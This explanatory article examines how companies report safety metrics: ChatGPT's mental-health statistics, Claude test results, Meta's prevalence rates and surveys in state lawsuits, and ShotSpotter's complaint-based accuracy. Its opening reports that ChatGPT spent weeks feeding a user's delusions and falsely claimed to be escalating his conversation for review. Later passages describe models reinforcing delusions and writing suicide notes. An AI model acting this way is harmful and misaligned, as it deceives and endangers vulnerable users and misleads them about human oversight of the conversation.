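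One well-documented case suggests that detection is not always the obstacle. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks convincing a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

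### Three measures of improvement

The October post was mainly about an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's main claim was that answers falling short of its "desired behavior" had become 65% to 80% less common. The company wrote the descriptions of this behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and reviewed them with outside experts. It supported the claim with estimates from real conversations, automated scores on difficult test conversations, and ratings by clinicians.

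| Area | Fall in real conversations | Compliance on the automated test | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related signs | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 answers) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 answers) |

The first two columns of results compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. All three measures show an improvement, which is better evidence than any one alone, though the size of the improvement varies widely. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%.

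The estimates from real conversations are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI published only the relative fall of 65%. In a million conversations about suicide, that could mean bad answers dropped from 100,000 to 35,000 or from 1,000 to 350. A bad answer here is any answer that does not "fully comply" with the taxonomy, which may include answers that omit a helpline number as well as answers that encourage self-harm. Even the absolute rate would therefore need a breakdown by severity.

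OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the new automated tests around cases its existing models were handling poorly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Testing hard cases is a sensible way to find faults, but it leaves out many conversations that the older models handled well, so it is unlikely to reveal new mistakes in those.

The October post presents 92% and 97% as compliance with desired behaviour. The addendum gives almost identical scores, 0.926 and 0.976, for the "not_unsafe" metric, which covers only content that OpenAI's policy disallows. The scores for the August model also match. The standards differ because an answer can contain no disallowed content and still fail to guide a suicidal person towards help. If both documents report the same test, readers of the post could easily think the model had passed a stricter one.

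Weeks later, OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1 gave the August model a score of 0.688 for emotional reliance, up from 0.507, although the model was the same. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. The card also listed the older models' scores beside the new one's, and they show that some of the earlier improvement was lost. GPT-5.1 Instant failed on 11.7% of the mental health cases, compared with 5.6% for the October model, and on 5.5% of the emotional reliance cases, compared with 1.4%.

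#### How often the clinicians agreed

More than 170 clinicians contributed to the October work, some by writing ideal answers and some by rating the models' answers. OpenAI reports that raters agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which it calls fair reliability.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

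Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers. The statistic κ compares their agreement with chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each clinician calls half of the answers desirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.48. If each calls 80% desirable, chance agreement is 68% and κ is only 0.19. OpenAI does not publish what share of answers its clinicians called desirable, so readers can't tell which κ is closer to the real one.

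Disagreement of this kind is normal in mental health care and doesn't mean the clinicians were careless. But a score of 92% can't be read as "right 92% of the time", because one clinician would disagree with another on about a quarter of answers. Where clinicians differ, OpenAI decides which judgment its taxonomy follows.

Narrower questions may make ratings more consistent. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of an open-source safety test, clinicians rated simulated conversations on a 30-item form, with a single criterion and brief guidance for each item. But whoever writes such detailed items makes some of the judgements that would otherwise be left to the clinicians.

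### What companies have published since

OpenAI has published several updates without repeating its estimate of how many users are in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions more than 900 million weekly users and new tests based on long simulated conversations, but gives no new figures for the share of users in distress. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. In tests on difficult cases, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI again published only the relative changes, without the starting points.

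By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If the share estimated in October 2025 still held, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Without a new estimate, nobody outside the company can tell whether that share has changed.

OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, is mostly about how long they use ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. When a break reminder appeared, nearly half stopped or paused within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its measures work, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, and a comparison group without reminders would show how many. Time spent is also a weak proxy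 for harm, since even a short conversation can be dangerous.

Anthropic published test results for its Claude models in December 2025. It ran three tests on suicide and self-harm, without the standing instructions that Claude normally receives on its website.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
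| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The figures are the percentages of responses that were appropriate by Anthropic's own standard. On single messages, all three models look almost equally safe. In longer conversations, Opus 4.1 failed in 44% of scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 14%. If Anthropic had published only the first row, readers would not have seen the improvement or most of the remaining failures.

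Anthropic does not estimate how many of its users are in crisis, although a small AI model scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with sources of help. Counting how often the banner appears would be a first step toward an estimate. In a separate analysis of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that users' messages typically became more positive as they talked to Claude, and interpreted this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But people entering a manic episode may also sound happier, and the analysis can't show how users felt the next day.

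Neither Google nor Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, appears to have published comparable shares of users in distress. OpenAI therefore deserves credit for voluntarily publishing figures it must have known would produce alarming headlines. It also stated many of the limitations itself. If critics treat 1.2 million as proof that ChatGPT is unusually dangerous, they give other companies a reason not to publish their own figures.

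But outsiders can't check the result, because the conversations are private and the October post describes the taxonomies without reproducing them. A researcher who suspects that the suicide category is too narrow can't apply a wider one to the same messages. The figures are useful as evidence that many users are in distress, but much less useful for judging how well ChatGPT responds to them or for comparing it with its rivals.

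### Clinical tests by outsiders

Independent researchers can choose their own definition of a bad answer, although they can't count real users. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest such test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Automated graders looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

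The results support the companies' claims of progress. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. These rates do not apply to the public, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases and tested the older models outside the apps that most people had used.

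Transluce also found that help and harm often occur in the same answer. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes how a model may urge a user to seek support and still write the suicide-related story or farewell note the user asked for. Such an answer would pass a check for referrals to help but fail a check for harmful assistance.

Transluce released its transcripts, grading rules and more than a million grading results, so anyone who disagrees with its definitions can apply others. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access under legal agreements, and Transluce published a template of the agreements.

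Smaller studies are less consistent. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 doctors and psychologists in training played patients in crisis and rated ChatGPT above 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and appropriateness, though they considered it less suitable for psychosis. A study with 20 raters and three scenarios can show that ChatGPT often gives sensible answers, but it is far too small to measure rare failures.

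A test of the teenage version of ChatGPT had much less favourable results. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the new version. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the Institute thought it should have. The Institute is part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media and receives some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests.

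Common Sense Media's testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. By OpenAI's reasoning, a missing alert in the first hours is not a failure because the system is not yet on, but a parent who has just linked the accounts and believes it is on would probably disagree.

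### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of deceiving adults as well as hurting children. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, contrasted OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is safe with the harms she alleges. Florida had made a similar case in June, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks, according to State AG Report.

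OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. The courts have yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

A claim of deception depends on what OpenAI led customers to believe, so the states may not need to prove how often ChatGPT harms people. The October 2025 figures could help either side. OpenAI can point out that it told the public about users in distress and about imperfect answers. The states can reply that the company knew how many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, and that a 65% fall in bad answers gives a parent little idea of how many remain. The states may also be able to obtain internal records through the courts, including the absolute failure rates that OpenAI left out of its post.

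## Prevalence rates in content moderation reports

State attorneys general had already brought a similar case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and many internal records did become public in that case. They include surveys in which users reported far more harm than seems consistent with Meta's published figures.

The published figures are estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that were of rule-breaking content. Meta gives a separate rate for each type of violation. For July to September 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. In a May 2020 survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had seen hate speech or discrimination. The whole difference in size could arise because Meta's estimate counts views and the survey counts people. It is harder to measure how much of the difference comes from Meta's definition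 of hate speech, which Meta has since changed.

### How Meta estimates prevalence

To estimate prevalence, Facebook takes a sample of the occasions on which someone saw a piece of content. Reviewers label each one according to the company's rules, and the company divides the number of violations by the size of the sample. If reviewers checked 200,000 views and found hate speech in 210 of them, the calculation would be

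prevalence = violating views / all sampled views = 210 / 200,000 = 0.105%

Because the company samples views, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. This weighting makes sense because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Sampling also has a major advantage over counting complaints or removals, because it includes violations that users, moderators and software missed.

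Facebook lists four reasons why people see harmful content. The company may find it too late, take time to review it, wrongly decide to leave it up, or never find it. All four concern content that breaks the rules. The list omits harmful content that the rules allow, and a reviewer who finds such a post in the sample has to label it as acceptable.

Facebook compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air and describes it as the percentage of times someone sees "something that is harmful". But the company itself decides which content counts as harmful, a decision that environmental regulators make for air pollutants. The rate also gives every violation in a category the same weight, so a crude insult counts as much as a months-long campaign of abuse if both get the same number of views.

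YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its guidelines. It was 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020. This rate and Meta's 0.10% to 0.11% don't show which service was safer, because YouTube's covers all its rules while Meta's covers only hate speech, and watching a video is different from scrolling past a post. When YouTube introduced the measure in 2021, it warned that the rate might rise temporarily after a policy change, because its systems would need time to find the newly banned videos.

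### The proactive rate

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also includes a proactive rate, the share of violating content Meta acted on that it found before users reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this rate was 24% when the company began publishing it, 88.8% in the first quarter of 2020 and 95% in the second, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*.

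Facebook's 95% figure for hate speech is its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that its software found without a user report. The rate leaves out hate speech that stays up, so the company could have removed far less than 95% of the total. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful comments and the company removes 1,000 of them, 950 found by its software and 50 reported by users. The proactive rate is 95%, although 9,000 comments are still up. If users then stopped reporting, the rate would rise to 100% with no improvement in the software.

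This confusion may have come up in court. Facebook argued in a New Mexico trial in September 2026 that it removes 99% of content that violates its standards, according to Schuettler's (2026) Associated Press report, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*. If the 99% was a proactive rate, most violating content could still have stayed up.

The number of removals is no better than prevalence as a measure of harm, because it also depends on how much a platform detects. Instagram acted on about 808,000 hateful posts in the first quarter of 2020 and 3.3 million in the second. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributed the increase largely to better detection.

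### What users reported in Meta's surveys

Two Meta surveys asked users directly about their experiences. The Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, or TRIPS, ran across several of Meta's apps. An internal Instagram memo called it "our north star, ground-truth measurement", according to Business News Orange County's *Meta 'misled' the public through a campaign that downplayed the amount harmful* (2023), a repost of a Business Insider article. Meta used the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, as the basis for a more detailed survey of Instagram users from 27 June to 8 July 2021.

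The BEEF slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, give the exact questions. One was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. TRIPS offered the same three answers. The main results for both surveys include only people who chose the last seven days. According to a Meta research page, the middle option reduces over-reporting, because people who are asked only about the past week tend to mention older incidents too.

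The following table compares the survey results with the published rates. The BEEF figures and the 2021 rates come from the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta.

| Harm | Published share of views | Survey respondents, past seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.10–0.11% (July to September 2020) | 19.3% on Instagram and 17.6% on Facebook saw hate speech or discrimination (TRIPS, May 2020) |
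| Bullying and harassment on Instagram | 0.05–0.06% (July to September 2021) | 28.3% saw bullying; 8.1% were targets (BEEF) |
| Suicide and self-injury on Instagram | Under 0.05% (July to September 2021) | 6.7% saw self-harm (BEEF) |
| Unwanted sexual advances on Instagram | None | 11.9% of all respondents; 13.0% of those aged 13 to 15 (BEEF) |

The periods don't match exactly. The hate speech survey came at least a month before the quarter in the first row, and BEEF overlapped with its quarter by only about a week. Nothing suggests that the level of harm changed enough in between to matter much.

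#### Two survey figures that are easy to misread

Some accounts give the share of 13-to-15-year-olds who received unwanted advances as 24.4% rather than 13.0%. The higher figure appears in an email sent to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021 by Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant. Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that the 24.4% covers only teenagers who had at least one bad experience that week. According to the BEEF slides, 54.1% of the age group did. Multiplying 24.4% by 54.1% gives about 13% of the whole age group, so the two figures are consistent.

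Bejar also told Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the past week. This seems to be the 51.6% of BEEF respondents who said yes to at least one question. But the survey covered 22 issues, including too many ads, trouble posting a picture and the app crashing. Someone whose only complaint was about advertising would count towards the 51.6%, so the figure is a poor measure of harm, though a reasonable one of dissatisfaction with Instagram. It also understates the share of users with at least one problem on the full list, because each person answered questions about only five of the 22 issues, chosen at random.

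### How much of the gap comes from the unit

Prevalence counts views, while the surveys count people, and one person has many views. Suppose a user sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, and each has a 0.1% chance of being hate speech. If the views are independent of each other, the chance of seeing at least one hateful post in the week is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 75%

Meta's published rate is therefore compatible with three-quarters of users seeing hate speech every week, about four times the share in the survey. The figure of 1,400 views a week is an assumption, but 214 a week, or about 30 a day, would be enough to produce the survey's 19.3%. Social Media Today suggested that Meta was using a "law of averages" to make the problem look smaller. Even if Meta calculated the rate per view correctly, it looks reassuring to someone who forgets how many views a person has.

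In practice, views are not independent. Someone who follows angry political pages may see hate speech every day, while someone who follows gardeners may never see it. This clustering lowers the number of people who see hate speech without changing its prevalence. Every row in the table below has a prevalence of 0.1% and 1,400 views per user, but fewer users see hate speech in each successive row.

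| Share of users whose feeds contain any hate speech | Average hateful views per affected user per week | Share of all users who see at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 47% |
| 20% | 7 | 20% |
| 5% | 28 | 5% |

The third row is close to the TRIPS result. If a fifth of users each saw about seven hateful posts a week, the published rate and the survey could both be right, even if Meta and its users defined hate speech the same way. The gap between 0.1% and 19.3%, which the states and many news reports emphasized, is therefore weak evidence that Meta's definition is too narrow.

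Prevalence is a poor guide to how many people a problem affects. A parent would want to know whether one teenager in two or one in twenty sees self-harm content in a week, and how much the worst-affected teenagers see. To answer that, Meta could draw a random sample of users, label everything each of them saw in a week, and publish the results by age.

### What the definition leaves out

Isolating the effect of the definition requires keeping the unit the same. Reviewers could label a sample of a million views twice, once by Meta's rules and once by what ordinary users consider hateful. If 1,000 views were of content that broke the rules and 5,000, including those 1,000, were of content that users consider hateful, prevalence would be 0.1% by Meta's rules and 0.5% by users' judgment. Meta's definition would leave out four-fifths of the views of content that users consider hateful.

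In 2021, Bejar wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta did not know what share of the content people experienced as harassment or racism broke its policies, and he asked for research to find out. He guessed that the share might be in single digits.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the gap is large. Meta's definition of hate speech in 2020 covered violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority, slurs, and calls for exclusion or segregation. The hate question in BEEF was much broader, asking whether people had seen anyone "discriminating against people" because of their gender, religion, race or another part of their identity. Bejar gave Zuckerberg the example of Bejar's own 16-year-old daughter. When she posted about cars on Instagram, someone told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her badly, but Bejar considered it "far from being policy violating".

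An internal Facebook study based on 2018 data offers similar evidence. Users rated "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the rules, as just as harmful as content that broke them. However, the study measured how harmful the content seemed, and the slide that Bejar highlights does not establish how much borderline content people see.

Bejar also estimated that only 1% of users with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down in 2% of those reports. The 2% figure does not show how much of the reported content was within the rules, because some content that broke them may have stayed up by mistake. Also, if the estimate started from the same 51%, some of the bad experiences had nothing to do with other people's posts. The Tennessee Attorney General goes further and alleges that most bullying content on Instagram does not violate the rules. That fits Bejar's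 account, but nobody has published the double labelling that would confirm it.

The omission is clearer for unwanted sexual advances, because Meta publishes no prevalence rate for them. Among BEEF respondents who had received one in the past week, 68.6% said they received it in a direct message and 93.8% said it came from someone they didn't know. A sample of only posts and comments would miss most of these advances, even with a broader definition of harassment.

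### The January 2025 rule change

In January 2025, Meta changed both its rules and how it enforced them. It rewrote its hate speech policy, now called the Hateful Conduct policy, to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted. For example, users may now describe being gay or transgender as a mental illness, which used to count as a violation.

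The enforcement changes affected other policies too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company focused its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, and relied more on user reports for less serious ones. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more confidence before removing a post.

Narrower rules lower the hate speech rate because fewer posts count as violations, while looser enforcement raises it because posts that still break the rules stay up longer. Suppose that 1,000 of every million views are of posts that break the hate speech rules. New rules then permit the posts that account for 300 of those views, leaving 700. If weaker enforcement adds 300 views of posts that are still banned, the total returns to 1,000.

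| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence under the rules in force | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Prevalence under the old rules | 0.10% | 0.13% |

The published rate would stay the same even though people would be seeing 30% more of what Meta used to call hate speech. The true increase would probably be larger, because the newly permitted posts would also stay up longer and attract more views.

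Meta reported that prevalence remained largely unchanged for most types of violation in the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases to people sharing more violating content, and the second also to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta also removed less content in many areas, and its proactive rates fell. It had deliberately stopped looking for some violations, so the lower proactive rates do not mean that its software had become worse.

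Meta acknowledges in *Getting better at measurement* (2022) that changes to its policies or methods "inherently change the metrics calculations themselves". It has a procedure for correcting errors in past data, but a rule change is not an error, so the old figures remain unchanged. To produce comparable figures, reviewers would have to label some of the 2024 samples under the new rules or some of the 2025 samples under the old ones. Until Meta publishes such figures, readers can't use its hate speech rates to judge whether people saw more hate after January 2025.

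#### Fewer enforcement mistakes

Meta's main claim was that the change had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction later exceeded 75%. A mistake here is the removal of content that did not break the rules. The figure excludes failures to remove content that did break them, which are arguably more dangerous errors.

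A company can reduce its number of mistaken removals by removing fewer posts. If it removes a million posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150,000 mistakes. If it removes 500,000 at the same error rate, it makes 75,000, even though it is no better at identifying posts that break its rules.

Meta's later figures suggest that part of the improvement came from removing less content. In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two in every 10 removals may have been wrong, excluding large spam attacks. In a later report, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, it said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in 10 was still wrong. The comparison is rough, because the 75% reduction in mistakes applies only to the United States and the later figures are global. But if the share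 of wrong removals fell by at most half while the number of mistakes fell by three-quarters, Meta must have been removing much less.

According to the same report, less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content published was removed in error. As with facial recognition, the larger denominator produces a more favorable rate. The figure of one in 10 is more informative for someone whose post has been removed.

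#### Counts by outsiders

Outsiders can apply one definition of harm to the periods before and after a policy change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta reduced its content moderation. It found that violent threats had increased sharply, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports a fourfold rise.

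Meta questioned the findings and said that, by its own data, the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. The findings and Meta's claim could both be true, because Meta's 2025 data use the new definition and cover all content, of which comments to politicians are a tiny part. Meta also counts violent threats separately from hate speech, so a stable hate speech rate is weak evidence that threats were stable. The nonprofit's count has weaknesses too. Members of Congress are unusual targets, and a change of government in the middle of the period could have made people angrier regardless of what Meta did.

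A survey of about 7,000 active users also found a surge in harmful content, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta Platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* (2025). The survey is weaker evidence of a change because campaign groups ran it and publicity about Meta's new rules may have made users more alert to such content.

### The latest reports

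Changes in how reviewers label content, like changes in the rules, can make prevalence rates hard to compare over time. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that prevalence had risen for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. It attributed this largely to better reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The reviewers were presumably recognizing violations they would previously have missed, in which case the earlier rates were too low.

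Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also announced a switch from quarterly to half-yearly publication. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the most recent figures, for the second quarter of 2026. The rate for violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled in 18 months:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
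| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content; work to reduce mistakes |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Mainly changes in labelling, made in the third quarter |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each explanation is plausible, but together they make the trend almost impossible to interpret, because the increase reflects both what people saw and how reviewers labelled it. Meta could separate the two effects by having its retrained reviewers label a sample from 2024.

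Over the same half-year, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, which it now uses to find violations that its older systems missed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), AI will also help measure prevalence, starting with the next reports.

AI labelling would allow much larger samples, and Meta reported in 2025 that language models were already outperforming people in some policy areas. But if similar models both moderate the content and label the sample, they may make the same mistakes in both tasks. A model that doesn't recognize a new slur will leave up posts that use it and then label them as harmless in the sample. Measured prevalence would fall even though people saw as much abuse as before. Human reviewers could check for this by labelling part of each sample without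 seeing the model's labels.

### Meta's defence

Meta said the states' complaint "mischaracterizes our work using selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". There is also a good argument for counting rule-based errors, because reviewers can label them more consistently than users can judge harm. The BEEF question on violence asked whether "violent, bloody, or disturbing images" had bothered the respondent, and those images could include news footage of a war. A company that counted every yes as a failure would be under pressure to remove journalism.

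In 2019, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of academics that worked with Meta, judged the company's metrics to be reasonable ways of measuring violations and in line with best practice. Meta also committed to an independent audit of the metrics in 2021.

The panel was assessing whether the metrics show how well Meta enforces its policies, and a definition based on those policies is right for that purpose. But Meta also presents the same numbers as a measure of safety. According to internal documents quoted by the Tennessee Attorney General, Meta told employees to call prevalence "the most important measure of a healthy online community" and encouraged them to use the reports as evidence of "platform safety". A claim about safety also has to account for harmful content that the policies allow, and Meta had surveys that covered some of it.

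Publishing those surveys would not have required Meta to ban more speech. Bejar, its best-known critic on this subject, told Zuckerberg that he did not think more content review was the solution. He wanted Instagram to tell people when their comments had hurt someone, assuming that many would then behave better.

### The lawsuits

In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court in California. Their complaint alleged that the company promoted low prevalence rates to create the impression that its platforms were safe, while leaving out survey results that showed much more frequent harm. By late 2025, they were arguing that Meta had suppressed a survey that conflicted with the metric it promoted. Tennessee sued separately in its own courts. When its lawyers asked Bejar whether he believed Zuckerberg and other leaders had focused on prevalence because it gave a distorted picture of safety,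 he answered, "I do." Bejar was a well-informed insider, but his opinion doesn't prove what Zuckerberg intended.

New Mexico, which also sued on its own, was the first to win. In March 2026, a jury there set penalties at $375 million in a case about Meta's protections for minors. After a second phase of the trial, the total reached $942 million, according to Schuettler.

On 29 June 2026, the judge in the federal case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, denied Meta's request to reject the remaining 29 states' claims without a trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the evidence left factual disputes for a jury to settle. The states had put forward more than 100 allegedly deceptive statements, but neither side had identified exactly which ones the case would rest on, so she declined to rule on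 any specific statement.

One of the statements the judge mentioned was Zuckerberg's 2021 description of Meta's reporting on the prevalence of harmful content as a "model". Meta argued that this was an opinion protected by the First Amendment. The judge found that a jury could regard it as commercial speech, which has no such protection if it is misleading. She did not decide that it was misleading.

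Bejar testified in August 2026. That month, Meta agreed to settle the multistate case for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, though Schuettler puts the maximum at $18 billion. The resulting consent judgment includes rules on how Meta measures harm. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

On 25 September 2026, a second New Mexico jury found Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy. Schuettler reports that the jury also found the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including COVID-19 misinformation. The verdict does not mean that those claims were true, and it did not settle the dispute over Instagram's surveys. The multistate case ended in a settlement, so no jury in it will decide whether Meta's prevalence figures misled the public.

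## Error rates that count only the errors someone reports

Meta samples views to estimate prevalence, but many deployers rely on complaints instead, which costs less. They count a decision as wrong only if someone complains and wins, and count every other decision as correct. People may stay silent because they never learned of the decision, didn't know how to object or expected to lose, but their silence still raises the system's accuracy score.

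In its simplest form:

reported error = true error × share who complain × share of those who succeed

Suppose a bank's software freezes 100,000 accounts for suspected fraud and is wrong about 10,000 of them. One in ten of the wrongly frozen customers complains, and 40% of those who complain succeed. The bank reverses 400 decisions:

0.4% = 10% × 10% × 40%

The bank can truthfully say that it overturned 0.4% of the decisions. If it calls the software "99.6% accurate", it is counting 9,600 errors as successes. It could also halve its reported error rate by hiding the complaint form or rejecting more complaints, without correcting a single mistake. (The formula ignores people who win a complaint about a decision that was right.)

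### ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy rate

ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones used to detect gunfire in more than 150 cities. Software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunshots and calculates where the rest came from. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police. SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%, where a false positive is an alert for gunfire that never happened.

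Both figures are based on customers' complaints. According to Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned, police departments report possible errors to ShotSpotter. The company reviews each report and decides whether it made a mistake, the police were wrong, or the system was never meant to detect the shot, for example because it was fired indoors. If no police department disputes an alert, it counts as correct.

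Edgeworth Economics checked that the company's data were complete and recalculated the rates. Its follow-up, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), put accuracy at 97.63% and the false positive rate at 0.36% for 2022, when the company sent out about 270,000 alerts.

Edgeworth also tested whether police departments that rarely report errors had inflated the result. When it excluded the tenth of clients that reported least, accuracy for 2019 fell only from 97.39% to 96.65%. But if nearly all departments leave most false alerts unreported, excluding those that report least will change little. Edgeworth did not check whether undisputed alerts were really gunfire, and it relied on the company's own rulings about the disputed ones.

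Police departments have an understandable reason not to report false alerts, because an officer who finds an empty street can't prove that nobody fired a gun there. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) cite police figures from Chicago, where officers found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts in 2020 and the first half of 2021. By comparison, a false positive rate of 0.36% amounts to about 2,400 false alerts for all of ShotSpotter's clients from 2019 to 2021. Many of the Chicago alerts may have been triggered by real gunfire, but the company counts every alert as real unless the police dispute it.

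SoundThinking has a web page headed *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?* The answer cites the 0.5% rate and Edgeworth but mentions no such test.

#### The New York contract

New York City's contract with the company has a different measure, which leaves out false alerts altogether. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula:

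performance = alerts / (alerts + undetected shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as noise)

If the company misses the 90% target in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. In February 2022, it sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, failed to detect 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, so it scored 105 / 135, or 78%. Under this formula, 165 more alerts, all triggered by backfiring cars, would have raised the score to 270 / 300, or 90%.

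A system's recall is the share of real events it catches, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are right. The contract's formula is meant to measure recall, but it assumes every alert is a real shooting. In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) called the target a "90% accuracy rate", which most readers would take to cover false alerts too.

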